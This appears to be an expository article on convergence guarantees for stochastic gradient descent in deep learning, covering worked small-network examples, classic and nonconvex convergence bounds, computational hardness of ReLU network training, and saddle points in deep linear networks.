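# Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient descent in deep learning, and how well they match real training

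## What a convergence guarantee for SGD says

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks, the mathematical functions behind modern image recognition, translation and chatbots. A network has adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Its training loss is a single number that measures how badly it does on a set of examples. SGD starts with random weights and repeatedly uses a few examples to estimate which small change to the weights would lower the loss, then makes that change. The method goes back to a 1951 paper by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

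A convergence guarantee for SGD is a theorem about where SGD ends up. The theory is old and fairly complete for losses shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss can have many valleys of different depths, separated by ridges and flat stretches, and SGD measures only the local slope, so it could stop almost anywhere. Yet it usually brings a large network's training loss close to the lowest possible value. Mathematicians have spent much of the past decade trying to prove that this must happen, or to find the conditions under which it can fail.

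### The network, the loss and the update

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to it. Much of the theory concerns the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The width m is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. For fixed data, what the network computes depends only on the weights.

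A network with one neuron and two weights, f(x) = v · max(0, w·x), illustrates the mechanics. The training set has n = 2 examples, with target output 2 for input 1 and target output 4 for input 2. The loss on one example is half the squared error, and the training loss F is the average over both. When w is positive, F = 1.25 (vw − 2)², so every positive pair of weights with product 2 fits the data perfectly.

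SGD picks a random mini-batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the list of slopes, one for each weight), and moves every weight against its slope by an amount set by the step size η:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient on the mini-batch)

Here the slope in w is error × v × x, and the slope in v is error × w × x. With η = 0.1, mini-batches of one example, and initial values w = 1 and v = 0.5, the first two steps are as follows.

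| | Example | Error | Slope in w | Slope in v | New w | New v | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 | 0.5 | 2.81 |
| Step 1 | x = 1, target 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.50 | 1.075 | 0.650 | 2.12 |
| Step 2 | x = 2, target 4 | −2.60 | −3.38 | −5.60 | 1.413 | 1.210 | 0.11 |

The second step changes the weights far more than the first, partly because its example has a larger input and partly because both weights have grown. The slope depends on the current weights, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty in the theory.

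### Where the steps can come to rest

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. If gradient descent lands exactly on one, it stays there. The curve below plots a loss against a single weight and has one stationary point of each kind.

```
|  \           B                                  /
|   \         ___                                /
|    \       /   \    C                         /
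|     \     /     \_______           E         /
|      \___/              \         ___       /
|        A                 \       /   \     /
|                           \     /     \___/
|                            \___/        F
|                              D
+--------------------------------------------------- w
```

D is the global minimum, the lowest point on the whole curve. A and F are local minima, lower than the points around them. F is also near-global if the stated margin is wide enough to include it, but A is a poor local minimum by any reasonable margin. B and E are maxima. C is a shelf, where the slope is zero but the curve keeps falling to the right. It is the closest one-dimensional equivalent of a saddle. A true saddle needs at least two weights, and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Removing the ReLU from the example above gives f(x) = v·w·x, whose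 loss has a saddle at w = v = 0. The loss there is 5, and it falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

With the ReLU back in, the example has a worse trap. For any negative w, the neuron outputs zero on both inputs, so the loss is 5 and the gradient is zero. The neuron is dead, and further SGD steps leave w unchanged. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) defines a local minimum as a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point, and calls it strict if the loss is lower than at every other nearby point. By that definition, every point in the dead region is a local minimum, though not a strict one. A guarantee that SGD converges to a local minimum can therefore be true but of little use, since it allows training to get stuck at a loss of 5.

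Training can often get only near a global minimum. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It approaches zero as that probability approaches 1, but cannot reach zero with finite weights. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, until the cross-entropy reached 0.001, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.9% for the correct class.

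### Which loss, and which kind of descent

The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, and it is what users of the network care about. A network can have zero training loss and a large population loss, so a theorem about the training loss alone does not bound the population loss.

SGD can minimise either the training loss or the population loss, depending on how it picks its examples. The survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the cases. If each step draws at random from a fixed training set with replacement, SGD minimises the training loss. If each step draws new examples from the underlying distribution, it minimises the population loss. Drawing from a finite set without replacement can be treated as either case until the set runs out, after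 which the standard analysis no longer applies. Most practical training goes through the data without replacement, reshuffles and starts again, so it only roughly fits the textbook assumption.

Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all n examples. On the two-weight example, its first step moves to w = 1.19, v = 0.88 and brings F to 1.15, whereas the SGD step brought it to 2.12. Weissmann writes an SGD step as a full-batch step plus an error that averages to zero, given everything that has happened so far. In gradient flow, a further simplification, the step size shrinks to zero, so the weights move along a smooth path whose velocity is minus the gradient, and the loss can never rise. Proofs are easiest for gradient flow, harder for full-batch descent, where a finite step can overshoot, and hardest for SGD, where a step may raise the loss even when η is small. Many theorems that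 people cite as being about SGD cover only gradient flow or only full-batch descent.

*Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compares SGD with full-batch gradient descent for training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. With identical settings, SGD classified 95.70% of held-out images correctly and full-batch descent 75.42%. Both made the same number of passes over the data, so SGD took 117,000 steps and full-batch descent took 300. Full-batch descent reached 95.68% with 3,000 steps, a cap on the size of the gradient, an explicit penalty on gradient size and a retuned step size. A full-batch theorem can therefore describe a procedure that works on real networks, but that procedure and its settings differ from the usual ones.

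### The random start

Training cannot start with all weights equal. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the layer behaves as if it had a single neuron. Random initialisation prevents this. The weights usually come from a Gaussian or uniform distribution centred on zero, and the most important choice is the variance.

The reason is that the effects of the layers multiply. If each layer rescales its signal by a factor c, then L layers rescale it by c to the power L, and in a deep network that is enormous or practically zero unless c is close to 1. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out the variance of the initial weights that keeps the signal steady going forward through the network and the variance that keeps the gradient steady going back. As a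 compromise between the two, they used 2 divided by the sum of the layer's input and output widths, which is called Xavier scaling after Glorot's first name. The derivation treats the activation as linear. ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero and so halves the mean square of the signal. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) corrects for this by doubling the variance, to 2 divided by the number of inputs to each neuron, which is called He scaling after the paper's first author, Kaiming He. With 3×3 image filters and 512 channels, it gives weights of typical size 0.021. In the paper's tests, a 22-layer network trained under either scheme, but a 30-layer network trained with He scaling and stalled completely with Xavier scaling. The original argument was heuristic. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, later gave a proof for deep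 ReLU networks.

When the starting weights are random, a convergence theorem can at best hold with some probability. In the two-weight example, w and v are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, and gradient flow runs from there. If w starts negative, the neuron is dead from the outset. If both weights start positive, their product converges to 2 and the loss goes to zero. If w starts positive and v starts negative, v rises at a rate proportional to w while w falls at a rate proportional to the size of v, so the outcome depends on which is larger in size. If w is larger, v becomes positive and the loss goes to zero. If v is larger, w reaches zero first and the neuron dies. The successful starts fill 135 of the 360 degrees around the origin, so gradient flow reaches the global minimum with probability 3/8.

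Suppose a network adds the outputs of m such neurons. A neuron with a good start cannot die while the total output is too low, and one surviving neuron is enough to fit both examples. Training therefore fails only if all m starts are bad, which has probability (5/8)^m. That is 62.5% for one neuron, 0.9% for ten, and less than one in ten thousand for twenty. This is what "with high probability over the initialisation" means: for any acceptable failure rate, there is a width beyond which the actual rate is lower. The probability refers to the draw of the starting weights, so longer training doesn't fix an unlucky draw, and the remedy is to draw again.

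### More weights than the data need

The extra neurons in that example only make a good fit easier to reach, since one neuron with the right weights already fits both points. A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, and most of the positive theorems depend on over-parameterisation in some way.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, so the training loss is zero. At an interpolating point each example has zero error and therefore zero gradient, so both the full gradient and the sampling noise are zero. If the second target in the example were 2 instead of 4, no weights would fit both examples, because the first is fitted only when vw = 2 and the second only when vw = 1. The best compromise would be vw = 1.2, with a training loss of 0.2, where the two gradients are equal and opposite. Full-batch descent would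 stop there, but SGD, using one example at a time, would keep jumping back and forth at any fixed step size. This is the usual situation outside interpolation. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026), SGD with a small fixed step settles into a neighbourhood of a minimum, and a common way to steady it is to reduce the step size over time.

Image classifiers are well inside the interpolating range. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, more than 200 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. *Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024) reports 50 runs at each of many training-set sizes, all of which ended with zero training error. Training error counts misclassified images, so zero error is a somewhat weaker condition than zero loss. Networks of this kind can also fit randomly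 assigned labels.

### Four questions

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a training run into architecture, data, task and learning rule, which includes the initialisation. A convergence theorem restricts each of these, and its usefulness depends on the restrictions. Four questions help identify them.

1. Which algorithm, and what step size? Gradient flow, full-batch descent and SGD are different objects, and a step size a million times smaller than anyone uses is a restriction too.
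2. Which networks and which data? The conditions may concern width, depth, the activation or the loss function, or they may require that no two training inputs coincide.
3. Which starting points? Some theorems hold from every start, some from almost every start, some with high probability over a particular random initialisation, and some only from a start already close to a solution.
4. What is the conclusion, and how fast does it arrive? It may be a stationary point, a local minimum or a near-global one, in the training loss or the population loss, after a stated number of steps or only eventually.

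The result above covers gradient flow for one layer of m ReLU neurons, trained on two positive inputs from a Gaussian initialization. The training loss goes to zero with probability 1 − (5/8)^m. Once the network's output for the input 1 exceeds 1, the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−10t), where t is the flow time. Reaching that point can take a long time if the weights start near zero.

Existing theorems make different tradeoffs. *Overparameterization of deep ResNet* (Ding, Chen and Li, 2021) studies deep residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, and estimates the depth and width at which the training loss falls below a chosen threshold with high probability. However, it requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLU, and its analysis relies on gradient flow and a limit of infinite size. The theorem presented in Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* covers SGD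 itself and ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. It requires a number of parameters polynomial in n, so its practical relevance depends heavily on which polynomial. Proofs for very wide networks often use the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes the network near its random initialization.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much to expect from guarantees. Simon and colleagues would rather have theories that accurately predict the average behaviour of training than rigorous worst-case bounds. That is a reasonable preference for anyone who wants to choose a step size, but only a proof or a counterexample can settle whether SGD could fail.

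### Two runs to measure against

The first run for comparison is the SGD run of Geiping and colleagues, which trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. The network's four successive blocks have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, the standard widths listed in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022). A channel plays roughly the part that a neuron plays in a plain layer, so m is in the hundreds. The run used mini-batches of 128 images and went through the data 300 times. The step size rose from 0 to 0.1 over the first five passes and then declined smoothly to zero.

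This run differs from plain SGD in several ways. Momentum of 0.9 carries part of each step over into the next. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, so the run doesn't minimise exactly the training loss. Random flips and crops enlarge the data set, and batch normalisation makes the network's output on one image depend on the others in its mini-batch. The run also sampled without replacement, but Geiping and colleagues got the same accuracy, 95.70%, when they sampled with replacement, so the textbook assumption of sampling with replacement seems harmless here.

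The second yardstick is the pre-training of Pythia, a family of language models with openly published training details. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), each step used about 2 million tokens. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) records that the full run took 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens, just under one pass over the original data set. The number of steps is close to that of the ResNet run, but there is far more data relative to the model's size. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model had about 730 training tokens per weight, whereas the ResNet had 224 weights per training image. Zero training loss is out of reach because a passage of text rarely determines its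 next word and the model has far too few weights to memorise the whole collection. Since nearly every mini-batch is new text, SGD is working on the population loss. A theorem that concludes "the training loss goes to zero" therefore doesn't apply to such a run, even approximately, though one about reaching the lowest loss available to the network still could.

Newer runs are larger in the same proportions. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the main training phase of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, used 5.93 trillion tokens, or nearly 850 per weight. Developers also rarely train language models with plain SGD. They usually use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, or more recently Muon, which transforms the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

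Training in a single pass is becoming less common because the supply of human-written text grows more slowly than the models do. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated with fresh data on models of up to 361 million parameters and found that a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five passes when there were up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when there were 300. Runs that repeat their data several times lie between the two yardsticks, because their sampling begins to resemble that of the ResNet run but the model is still too small to interpolate.

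## What can be proved for every smooth loss, and what cannot

The 1951 paper that introduced SGD was about experiments, not learning machines. An experimenter chooses a level x, such as the dose of a drug, and observes a noisy response whose average M(x) rises with x in some unknown way. The aim is to find the level θ at which the average response equals a target α. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed raising the level after a response below the target and lowering it after a response above the target:

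next level = level + ηₜ × (α − response)

Here ηₜ is the step size at step t. If M is the slope of a loss with a single weight, and α is zero, this rule is SGD. Robbins and Monro assumed that the responses are bounded and that M never decreases and has a positive slope at θ. They proved that the expected squared distance to θ then goes to zero, from any start, if the step sizes satisfy two conditions:

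η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞  and  η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the level travel any distance, so it can recover from a bad start. The second keeps the total effect of the noise finite, so the level can settle. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions, but steps of 1/t² shrink too fast to meet the first, and a constant step fails the second. *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent* (Bach, 2026) shows that, with a constant step on a quadratic loss, the variance around the minimum is roughly proportional to the step size once the effect of the start has faded. For the loss w²/2 and gradient noise of variance 1, the long-run variance is η/(2 − η), which is 0.053 at η = 0.1 and 0.026 at η = 0.05.

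The 1951 theorem assumes that the slope of the loss never decreases, which means the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Neural network losses don't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also gives no convergence rate.

### One inequality, summed over the run

*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) drops the assumption that the loss F is convex. It requires only that F has a lower bound and is β-smooth, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. The mini-batch gradient g must be correct on average, and its expected squared error must be at most σ². The proof is short enough to give in full.

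Smoothness implies that the loss near any point w lies below a parabola of curvature β that touches it at w. For any other point u,

F(u) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(u − w) + (β/2) ‖u − w‖²

An SGD step moves the weights by −ηg. Putting that move into the inequality gives

F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) − η ∇F(wₜ)·g + (βη²/2) ‖g‖²

Now average over the random choice of mini-batch. The average of g is ∇F(wₜ), and the average of ‖g‖² is at most ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² + σ². Therefore

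E F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) − η (1 − βη/2) ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² + βη²σ²/2

This is the descent inequality. The middle term is the expected progress and grows in proportion to η. The last term is the increase in loss due to noise and grows with η². Without noise, the loss falls at every step for any η below 2/β. If η is at most 1/β, the bracket is at least one half.

Next, add up the inequality over T steps. Each intermediate loss appears once on each side and cancels. If Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, the total fall can't exceed Δ, so

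(η/2) × (sum of E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² over all steps) ≤ Δ + Tβη²σ²/2

Dividing by ηT/2 gives a bound on the average squared gradient over the run:

average of E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + βησ²

A larger step shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are equal at η = √(2Δ/(βσ²T)). Using that step, or 1/β if that is smaller, gives

average of E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2βΔ/T + 2σ√(2βΔ/T)

In a long run the second term dominates, and it shrinks like 1/√T.

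The bound is on the expected squared gradient averaged over the run, so it doesn't cover the last step. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the weights from a step picked at random, whose expected squared gradient equals that average. A single run can still return weights with a large gradient, so they also analyse a version that makes several independent runs and keeps the result with the smallest estimated gradient.

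For example, a ten-class classifier that starts by giving every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, so Δ is at most 2.3. Let T = 117,000, the number of steps in the ResNet-18 run of Geiping and colleagues, and suppose for illustration that β = 10 and σ = 1.

| Step size η | 2Δ/(ηT) | βησ² | Bound on the average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
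| 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.39 |

With the best step size, the bound guarantees a typical gradient length of about 0.2. At a step size of 0.1, the peak in the ResNet run, the bound is no better than the noise level, however long the run lasts. Guaranteeing a length of 0.01 would take 18 billion steps with a step size of η = 0.000005.

### A small gradient is not a low loss

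Even a gradient of exactly zero does not guarantee a low loss. A run that starts exactly at the saddle of the two-weight network without its ReLU never moves, so it satisfies the bound while its loss stays at 5. Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen divide convergence theorems into those about the gradient and those about the loss in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*. A theorem about the gradient implies one about the loss only under an extra assumption, such as the PL inequality. This inequality requires the squared norm of the gradient to be at least a constant times the difference between the loss and its lowest value. It makes every local minimum global, but it has to be proved for any given network.

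Fehrman and colleagues prove a theorem about the loss itself, without the PL inequality. They assume that somewhere the global minima form a smooth surface and that the loss curves upward in every direction away from it. SGD that starts close enough to that surface converges to it with high probability, given shrinking steps and large enough mini-batches. Because they don't know in advance which starting points are close enough, they run many independent copies from random starts and keep the best.

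If a share p of the starting region lies close enough, the chance that K copies all start badly is (1 − p)^K, just as with K neurons in the two-weight example. But the theorem gives no lower bound on p. If p halves with each added weight, the number of restarts needed doubles.

Since the squared gradient shrinks like 1/√T, reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of βΔσ²/ε⁴ steps. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that no algorithm that uses only noisy gradients and loss values can improve on this step count by more than a constant factor.

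Arjevani and colleagues construct a worst-case loss in which the weights form a chain. The gradient shows which weight to move next only after the previous one has moved, and noise hides even that on most draws. The chain has about βΔ/ε² links and each takes about σ²/ε² draws, so the total is about βΔσ²/ε⁴ draws. An algorithm can reduce the dependence on ε to ε⁻³ if it evaluates the same mini-batch at two different points and the mini-batch gradients change smoothly. Arjevani and colleagues show that this rate is also optimal.

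A neural network's loss need not resemble this chain, but because of the lower bound, a faster guarantee has to use some property of networks beyond smoothness.

Smoothness gives almost no guarantee of finding a global minimum. Suppose a loss is flat over a cube of side 1 except for a single smooth dent 0.1 wide. Until an algorithm hits the dent, every gradient it computes is zero, so the gradients give no information about where the dent is. With d weights, the dent could be in any of 10^d places, which is 100 billion billion for 20 weights. Smoothness limits only how deep a dent of that width can be. For this reason, according to *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017), a guarantee of reaching a near-optimal loss cannot hold for all smooth non-convex functions and also be independent of the number of weights.

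### Losses with no β

Real networks often violate even the smoothness assumption. In the two-weight network with positive w, the loss is 1.25 (vw − 2)² and its second derivative in w is 2.5v², which exceeds any fixed β once v is large enough. The ReLU also violates the assumption, because the slope in w jumps from −5v to 0 as w falls through zero.

The usual fix for the first problem is to assume (L0, L1)-smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient. It requires the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in absolute value, to be at most L0 + L1‖∇F‖ at every point. (L0 and L1 are unrelated to the depth L.) The function w⁴ satisfies this with L0 = 16 and L1 = 1, though it isn't β-smooth for any β. Starting from w = 3, gradient descent with η = 0.1 jumps to −7.8 and then to 182. With the step size 1/(L0 + L1‖∇F‖), which is smaller where the gradient is larger, it moves to 2.13 and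 then to 1.42. Gradient clipping, which many training runs use to cap the gradient's length, has much the same effect, and this is the main theoretical argument for it.

The condition still doesn't hold for every network. In the two-weight example, v = 100 and w = 0.02 fit both data points exactly, so the gradient is zero, yet the curvature there is 25,000. The curvature grows without limit as v increases and w shrinks to keep the fit exact, so no L0 is large enough. A realistic version of the assumption therefore has to apply only along the path that training takes.

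Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, tested a smoothness condition along training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model. The condition gives each layer its own pair of constants, since smoothness differs a lot between layers, and it tracked the measured smoothness better than a single constant did. The resulting analysis, called Gluon, covers optimisers such as Muon that treat each weight matrix separately, and its guarantees depend on each layer's constants instead of one global constant. Such conditions determine which steps are safe but, like β-smoothness, can't by themselves rule out a poor stationary point.

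### Why no theorem covers every network and dataset

A neural network's loss has much more structure than an arbitrary function, such as one that is flat on a cube except for a single dent, but this structure doesn't make finding a global minimum easy in every case. The evidence comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the time to solve them must grow with their size.

In the classic result, from 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all with a threshold activation, which outputs 0 or 1. They proved that deciding whether any weights make this network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all researchers believe, no algorithm solves all instances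 of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Threshold neurons have a zero gradient almost everywhere, so SGD couldn't train them anyway. Later hardness proofs cover ReLU networks. For a single ReLU neuron, it is easy to decide whether a perfect fit exists, but finding the best fit when none does is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether two ReLU neurons can fit the data perfectly is also NP-hard.

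Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that the problem stays NP-hard even when each input has only two coordinates, so low-dimensional data don't help in general. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a dataset that the network can fit perfectly exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four ReLU neurons can form a levee, a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. Froese and Hertrich place data points so that four neurons can fit them only with a levee running in one of a fixed list of directions, and the direction represents a choice in the puzzle. Because it is NP-hard to tell whether the best error is zero, it is also NP-hard to approximate the best error within any constant factor.

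Exact training may be harder still. The existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ) is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and is probably larger, partly because a solution may be an irrational number, such as √2, which nobody can write out in full and check.

*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ for specially designed architectures, and conjectured that the same holds for ordinary fully connected networks with one hidden layer. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proved it for such networks with ReLU activations, two inputs and two outputs. For activations that polynomials can't describe, the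 problem might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve it on every input, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results also estimate how long training must take. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, studied a single ReLU neuron and n examples with d coordinates each. The known exact method tries all of the roughly n^d ways a flat boundary can split the examples into those with positive output and those with zero output. Froese and colleagues showed that no method can bring the exponent substantially below d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

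Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. Each point has one of k colours, and the clique must use every colour once. For each point, the dataset has an example with label 1, placed on a circle in a plane reserved for that point's colour. For each pair of points that can't belong to the same clique, it has many copies of the midpoint between their two examples, with label 0. A neuron that outputs about 1 on both examples of such a pair also outputs about 1 on the midpoint, which causes many errors. The neuron can therefore reach the target error only by picking out a clique. Because the data have only 2k dimensions, a much faster training method would also solve the clique problem much faster.

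The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cN) steps for N variables, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis turned out to be false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, dates the first refutation, by OpenAI, to October 26, 2026, and a second, by Anthropic, to later that month. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to a power of order N log log N / √(log N), which grows slightly more slowly than 2^(cN) for every c.

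| Result about ReLU training | What it rests on | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard, even with two-dimensional data | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| ∃ℝ-complete with two inputs and two outputs | Probable gap between NP and ∃ℝ | Stands |
| W[1]-hard in the data dimension d | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Exponent of n can't fall substantially below d | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
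| No 2^o(n) method for n examples | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Time bounds for approximate training with two or more neurons | Gap version of the hypothesis | Lost its support |

W[1]-hardness, the third row, concerns whether some method could run in time f(d) times a fixed power of n, with the same exponent for every dimension d. Froese and colleagues ruled this out for one neuron, and Froese and Hertrich ruled it out for four neurons that fit the data perfectly. Both results assume that the problem classes FPT and W[1] are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that they are, but they may be different even though the hypothesis is false. The gap version in the last row implies the original hypothesis, so it is false too.

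The results in the fourth and fifth rows have lost their support but may still be true, and nobody has found a faster exact training method. Substitutes for them are available. Molter describes a new hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about cliques in a k × k grid of points. If true, it rules out exponents substantially below k for the ordinary clique problem, and the reduction by Froese and colleagues would extend that bound to ReLU training.

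Brunner and colleagues instead rely on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose running time has an exponent smaller than the size of the formula by a fixed power, and the new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than that. Where a reduction turns a formula of size s into about s training examples, the hypothesis still rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.99) on n examples.

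None of this brings exact training closer in practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so n^d has more than 14,000 digits. Reducing the exponent from d to √d would still leave a number with about 260 digits. The new 3-SAT algorithms are also far from practical, since *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of that type gains anything below about 2^6000 variables.

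### What worst cases imply for ordinary data

A hardness proof shows that any fast method must fail on some datasets, but the datasets in these proofs are contrived. They contain levees at prescribed angles and thousands of identical midpoints, structures that real image and text data do not have. The proofs also need the network to be small. Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden neurons than examples, because a two-layer ReLU network with at least n neurons can fit any n examples exactly, provided that no two identical inputs have different labels. Deciding whether a perfect fit exists is then trivial. Over-parameterisation removes this source of hardness, and the image classifiers that reach zero training error are heavily over-parameterised.

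This does not show whether SGD finds the perfect fit. One can build suitable weights directly from the data, but that is a different algorithm from SGD. In the two-weight example, gradient flow often failed to find a fit that one neuron could achieve.

Another limit is that the proofs for perfect fits rule out only approximations within a constant factor of the best error, whereas in practice a training loss of 0.001 is as good as zero. Froese and Hertrich expect that similar constructions would also rule out approximations within a fixed amount of the best error, but they leave this open. They think a proof for smooth activations such as sigmoids would need quite different techniques.

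The data may be the best reason for optimism. When training is hard, learning is also hard if the data can follow any distribution and the learner must return a network of the prescribed size. Froese and Hertrich point out that learning can become feasible under assumptions about the distribution, or if the learner may return a different kind of model. Training a much wider network than the task needs is one example of the latter.

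Language models such as Pythia have far fewer weights than training tokens, so guarantees that rely on width alone do not apply to them. Their training loss falls smoothly and predictably, but no one can compute the lowest loss that such a network could reach, so no one knows how far above that minimum training ends. A theorem that settled this would have to use some property of text that the contrived datasets lack, and no one has yet identified that property.

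## Deep linear networks and escape from saddle points

The bound of Ghadimi and Lan guarantees a small gradient, but a saddle has a small gradient too. Whether gradient descent really gets stuck at saddles is easiest to study in networks without activation functions. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions of its input x, however many layers it has, so it has few practical uses. But its weights multiply one another, which makes the loss non-convex, with saddles and flat stretches like those of ordinary networks. Here, though, mathematicians can describe all the stationary points.

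### No poor local minima

The smallest interesting case has two layers of width 1 and one training example, with input 1 and target 1. Its loss is F = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², with slope (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ in w₁ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ in w₂. Both slopes are zero only on the two curves of global minima where w₁w₂ = 1, and at the origin, where the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle because the Hessian there has eigenvalue −1 in the direction (1, 1) and +1 in the direction (1, −1).

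Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that this pattern holds for deep linear networks of any depth and widths under the squared loss. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other stationary point is a saddle. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had conjectured the result about minima in 1989. The proof requires at least as many inputs as outputs and some conditions that real data easily meet, such as no exact linear dependence among the input coordinates. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every convex differentiable loss, provided that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. The loss must be differentiable because a convex loss with kinks can create poor local minima even in a linear network.

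A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downward in some direction. Kawaguchi showed that all saddles are strict in a linear network with one hidden layer, but that some are not in a network with two or more. For example, all second derivatives of the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² are zero at the origin, and the loss falls only through the third-order term −w₁w₂w₃. When every weight is 0.01, each slope is about 0.0001 in magnitude, compared with 0.01 in the two-weight case.

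Kawaguchi also extended the result to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each ReLU switches on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness reduces the network to a linear one. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which ReLUs are on, so this extension is not evidence about real training.

### Why a random start misses the saddle

In the two-weight example, let s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₁ − w₂. One step of gradient descent multiplies s by 1 + η(1 − w₁w₂) and d by 1 − η(1 − w₁w₂). Near the saddle w₁w₂ is close to zero, so s grows by a factor of about 1 + η per step while d shrinks. Gradient descent can therefore converge to the saddle only if s becomes exactly zero, either because the run starts on the line w₁ = −w₂ or because a step lands on it. With η = 0.1, a step from off the line can land on it only if it starts on the hyperbola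 w₁w₂ = 11. The line and the hyperbola have no area, so a Gaussian start falls on them with probability zero.

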